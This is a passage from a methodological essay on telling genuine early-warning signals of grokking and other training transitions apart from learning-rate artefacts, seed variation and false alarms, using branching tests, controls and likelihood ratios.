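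For full-batch gradient descent, sharpness as a fraction of its limit is the learning rate times the sharpness, divided by 2. For AdamW with mini-batches, no simple formula is reliable, but simulations by Cai and colleagues can give a range. In one language-model run, the quadratic approximation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. The actual learning rate was therefore between 83% and 100% of the highest stable learning rate.

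### The branching test

All branches should start from the same parameters and optimizer state and train on the same batches in the same order. With AdamW, each step also shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so doubling the learning rate doubles this shrinkage, which matters for grokking. An extra branch with double the learning rate and half the weight decay keeps the shrinkage constant.

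The learning rate also affects when real transitions happen, which is the main difficulty with this test. In Xu's arithmetic experiments, the average time to grok fell from about 136,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 to about 200 at 0.01. At all six learning rates, the same four operations grokked and the same two did not. So if a statistic shifts earlier in the branch with the higher learning rate, that rate may have caused the shift directly, or it may have made the transition happen sooner.

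To tell these apart, researchers can plot the statistic against training loss or a measure of behaviour, as well as against the step number. The possible results include:

- The statistic shifts soon after the learning rate changes, whatever the network can do by then. The optimizer is the likely cause.
- The statistic shifts at the same level of behaviour in every branch, but at different steps. It probably follows the transition.
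- The statistic shifts at the same step in every branch. A particular batch or a scheduled change is the likely cause.

Checkpoints with the same training loss may have made different amounts of progress. During grokking, the training loss is close to zero for most of the run, so held-out loss is more useful. At the edge of stability, oscillation adds to the loss by an amount that can differ between learning rates. Briefly training a copy of each checkpoint at a low learning rate removes much of this extra loss. Researchers can then measure the loss on the copy and the curvature on the original checkpoint.

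How far a transition should move when the learning rate changes depends on what causes the transition. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes grokking as a chance escape from a region where the network performs poorly. In this theory, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If this held exactly, doubling the learning rate would cut a wait of 10,000 steps to its square root, 100. Xu found that the waiting time was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, which would give 5,000 steps. However, Xu used AdamW and the theory comes from a simplified model, so the two may not be directly comparable.

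A chance escape should also happen at very different times in otherwise identical runs. If the probability of escape is small and the same at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about equal to the average waiting time. Training several branches with the same learning rate but different data orders would test this.

### Seeds and controls

The random seed can affect the timing of a transition more than the learning rate does. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also trained transformers on SCAN, a task that turns commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Three runs at a learning rate of 0.0005 grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. With one run per learning rate, researchers could not distinguish a twofold effect of the learning rate from this variation.

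A good control run lacks the transition but otherwise differs from the original run as little as possible. Training on shuffled labels is such a control for generalization, and training a one-layer transformer is one for induction heads. Removing weight decay often prevents grokking, but it also changes the optimizer.

Xu compared ten successive parameter updates by calculating the inner product of every pair. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the resulting matrix shrank before generalization in all 12 runs that grokked with weight decay. It shrank in only one of 12 runs without weight decay, and that run also grokked, at step 41,700. The shrinking gap separates the two groups much better than the commutator defect, which also grows in the controls. However, weight decay is part of every update in the first group, so the shrinkage may reflect weight decay rather than approaching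 generalization. Runs on the two operations that never grokked even with weight decay would be a better control, but Xu left them out of the comparison.

### Interventions

An intervention also needs a baseline that accounts for differences between runs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that adding noise to raise the commutator defect made SCAN runs grok about 32% sooner, at around step 8,500. But undisturbed runs at the same learning rate grokked at steps 6,500 to 7,200 in one of the paper's experiments and at 9,500 to 17,500 in another. The apparent speedup may come from random variation or a difference in setup.

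The effect also differed between tasks. One large kick along the commutator direction brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500 on the parenthesis task, but prevented it within the training budget on SCAN. Repeated kicks made no difference in modular arithmetic. Earlier grokking on one task is therefore weak evidence that the defect causes grokking in general.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tested a different signal, spectral entropy, with a more careful control. Their measure is 1 if the activations in the last hidden layer vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In all ten of their main runs on modular arithmetic, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized, by an average of 1,020 steps.

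Truong and colleagues then mixed the network's representations during training to keep the entropy high, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to match their normal growth, the delay was about 8,300 steps, so a change in weight size does not explain the delay. But the mixing may have harmed learning in some other way. A disturbance of equal size that still allows entropy to fall would test this. Entropy also fell in simple fully connected networks that never grokked, so a fall in entropy is not enough to produce generalization.

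### An invented run

In this invented example, a network trains with full-batch gradient descent and no momentum. At step 10,000, the schedule doubles the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02, and sharpness falls from 200 to 100. Accuracy on a held-out task improves only at step 14,000. On a plot, the fall in sharpness looks like an early warning of the transition 4,000 steps later.

A simpler explanation is that sharpness followed the stability limit, which fell from 200 before the change to 100 afterwards. Sharpness was equal to the limit both times. To check this explanation, the researchers resume training from the checkpoint at step 10,000 with three different learning rates.

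| Learning rate from step 10,000 | Later sharpness | Share of stability limit | Step at which the task improves | Training loss at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 | 100% | 26,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100% | 18,000 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 100% | 14,000 | 0.30 |

All three branches improve on the task at a loss of 0.30, even though their sharpness values are 100, 200 and 400. The improvement depends on how far training has progressed, while sharpness depends on the learning rate. Comparing the branches at equal steps would make low sharpness look helpful, because at step 14,000 only the branch with the lowest sharpness has improved.

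The remaining tests support the same conclusion. Accuracy stays high for another 10,000 steps. With five other seeds, accuracy on the held-out task improves between steps 12,500 and 17,000, but sharpness always falls at exactly step 10,000, which suggests a scheduled cause. In a control with shuffled labels, sharpness also halves at step 10,000, and accuracy on the held-out task never improves.

The transition is therefore real, but the fall in sharpness is not a sign of it. The transition may still have affected curvature, because the stability limit can hide a change that would otherwise raise sharpness. Measuring single layers, or a branch that stays well below the limit, could reveal such a change. If sharpness had instead fallen to 100, half the limit, in the branch that kept a learning rate of 0.01, the learning rate would not explain the fall.

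### The value of an early warning

A signal that appears before every transition can still be nearly useless. Suppose that it appears in every run with a transition and in five of six runs without one. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if a transition is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is:

1 / (5/6) = 1.2.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the prior probability of a transition was 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.2, and the probability rises to about 55%. If the prior probability was 10%, it rises to only 12%. The absence of the signal is much more informative here, because the signal appears in every run with a transition.

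Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare ignoring false alarms to a mistake made in a California criminal trial. The prosecution argued that an innocent person was very unlikely to match a detailed description, and treated this as proof that a matching person was guilty. Researchers make a similar mistake if they study warning signals only in systems known to have had a transition. Their data can show how often the signal appears before a transition, but not how likely a transition is once the signal appears.

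In finance, for example, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that price variability rose before every known crash it examined. It also found seven strong rises that were not followed by a crash.

The alarm threshold also affects the likelihood ratio. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm set at two standard deviations detected up to 65% of collapses, with false alarms in about 10% of cases. This gives a likelihood ratio of up to 6.5, which would raise a prior probability from 50% to as much as 87%. At one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before a collapse, but more than half of the cases without a collapse also produced alarms, so the ratio was below 2. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the detection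 rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. It found that reliable detection can be difficult even when the system behaves exactly as the warning method assumes.

The prior probability that a transition is coming soon is lower in continuous monitoring, because most steps in a run do not come just before one. Suppose a run has one transition in 100,000 steps, and an alarm is useful only in the 2,000 steps before it. The prior probability at a random step is then 2%, and a likelihood ratio of 6.5 raises it to only 12%.

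Small samples also add uncertainty. Truong and colleagues note that ten detections in ten runs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%. By the same calculation, zero false alarms in ten control runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 31%. Perfect results across all 20 runs could therefore come from a signal with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 (69% divided by 31%).

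### Warning signals from physical systems

Many proposed early warnings rely on critical slowing down. Before some transitions, the system's current state becomes less stable, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuates more. In a one-parameter model with loss ½hx² and a learning rate of 0.01, a displacement halves in 69 steps if the curvature h is 1, but takes about 6,900 steps if h is 0.01. With constant gradient noise, the variance of x is approximately proportional to the learning rate divided by h, so the same drop in h makes the variance 100 times larger. This slowing occurs in a direction that is becoming flat, so sharpness, which measures the largest curvature, cannot detect it.

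Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for such fluctuations in the losses on individual examples. They calculate the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window of training steps, which shows which examples' losses rise and fall together. They use the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues, which they call spectral heat capacity, as a warning signal. They also use the participation ratio to estimate how many independent patterns of fluctuation are involved. The matrix's eigenvectors show which examples contribute to each pattern. The method does not need the Hessian.

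Hennick and Corlouer prove that spectral heat capacity gives early warning of transitions that involve critical slowing down. They tested it on deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a language model behave badly more generally. Transitions are known to occur in all of these settings, so the next test should use many runs without transitions.

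Changing the learning rate would be a particularly useful control. In the one-parameter model, doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the variance of x. If it also doubles every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, spectral heat capacity quadruples without any transition. The participation ratio stays the same because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the fluctuations. Plotting both statistics in the branching test would help distinguish a change in the size of the fluctuations from a change in how they are spread across directions.

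Not all transitions involve critical slowing down. If grokking is a chance escape over a barrier, the region the network leaves can remain equally stable until the escape. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that such transitions give no advance warning. It also describes how runs selected afterwards because they happened to move unusually far show rising variance, whether or not they end in a transition. Comparing only the seeds with the largest jumps could produce the same misleading rise.

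Warning signals can also be missing in systems without chance escapes. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that common signals can fail to appear before a collapse in simple ecological models, depending on the directions of the system's eigenvectors. In a neural network, a poor choice of test examples could similarly miss the direction that is becoming unstable. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions.

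Another proposal uses correlations between gradients. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) aligns runs by the step at which they grok and tracks a measure of the gradients' effective dimension around that step. The method allows negative controls and can show what typically happens at the transition. But aligning the runs requires knowing when they grokked, so a separate test is needed to show whether the measure can predict grokking in a new run.

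Forecasts of when a transition will happen should be compared with a simple baseline. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that the lead time of the commutator defect on SCAN grows as the grokking time to the power 1.18. A signal that always appeared at step 1,000 would give almost the same power, 1.17, between runs that grok at steps 2,000 and 100,000. As in modular arithmetic, slower runs may therefore get a longer warning mostly because the signal's own timing changes little.

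Truong and colleagues use spectral entropy to forecast the time remaining before grokking. Their forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% range of 6,000 steps either way. The entropy threshold was 0.61 for modular arithmetic and 0.655 for a task on permutations, so setting it for a new task may require runs that have already grokked. A fair test would fix the threshold and formula in advance, then compare the forecasts with the average grokking time in earlier runs.

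Ecologists have begun to test warning signals for more than whether they appear before a collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) sets out a sequence of checks for honey bee colonies: whether a collapse of the relevant kind is plausible, whether it would produce the signal, whether the signal is detectable in realistic data, and whether it separates colonies that collapse from those that survive. The signal in hive temperature gave no actionable warning. The same checks would suit neural networks, where controls are much easier to produce.

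### Common patterns and how to test them

| Observed pattern | Likely explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness shifts but stays at the same fraction of its limit | A change in learning rate | Branch from before the shift without the change |
| Loss and curvature jump, then return within a few steps | A loss spike | Compare behaviour before and well after; rerun with a lower β₂ |
| Sharpness rises under Adam while preconditioned sharpness stays flat | Adam adapting its step sizes | Continue from the same checkpoint with Adam's running averages fixed |
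| Gradient norm rises as the learning rate falls | Weight decay in normalized layers | Reduce weight decay in proportion to the learning rate |
| Noise scale rises as the loss levels off | A shrinking average gradient | Plot the squared mean gradient and the variance separately |
| The statistic shifts at the same step at every learning rate | A particular batch or a scheduled change | Change the data order or move the scheduled change |
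| Behaviour changes but sharpness does not | A small circuit, or sharpness held at its limit | Measure single heads and a branch below the limit |
| The signal appears in runs with and without the transition | Memorization or ordinary optimization | Calculate the likelihood ratio from matched controls |
| The statistic shifts at the same level of behaviour in every branch and in no control | A cause or by-product of the transition | Change the statistic directly, with a disturbance of equal size as a control |
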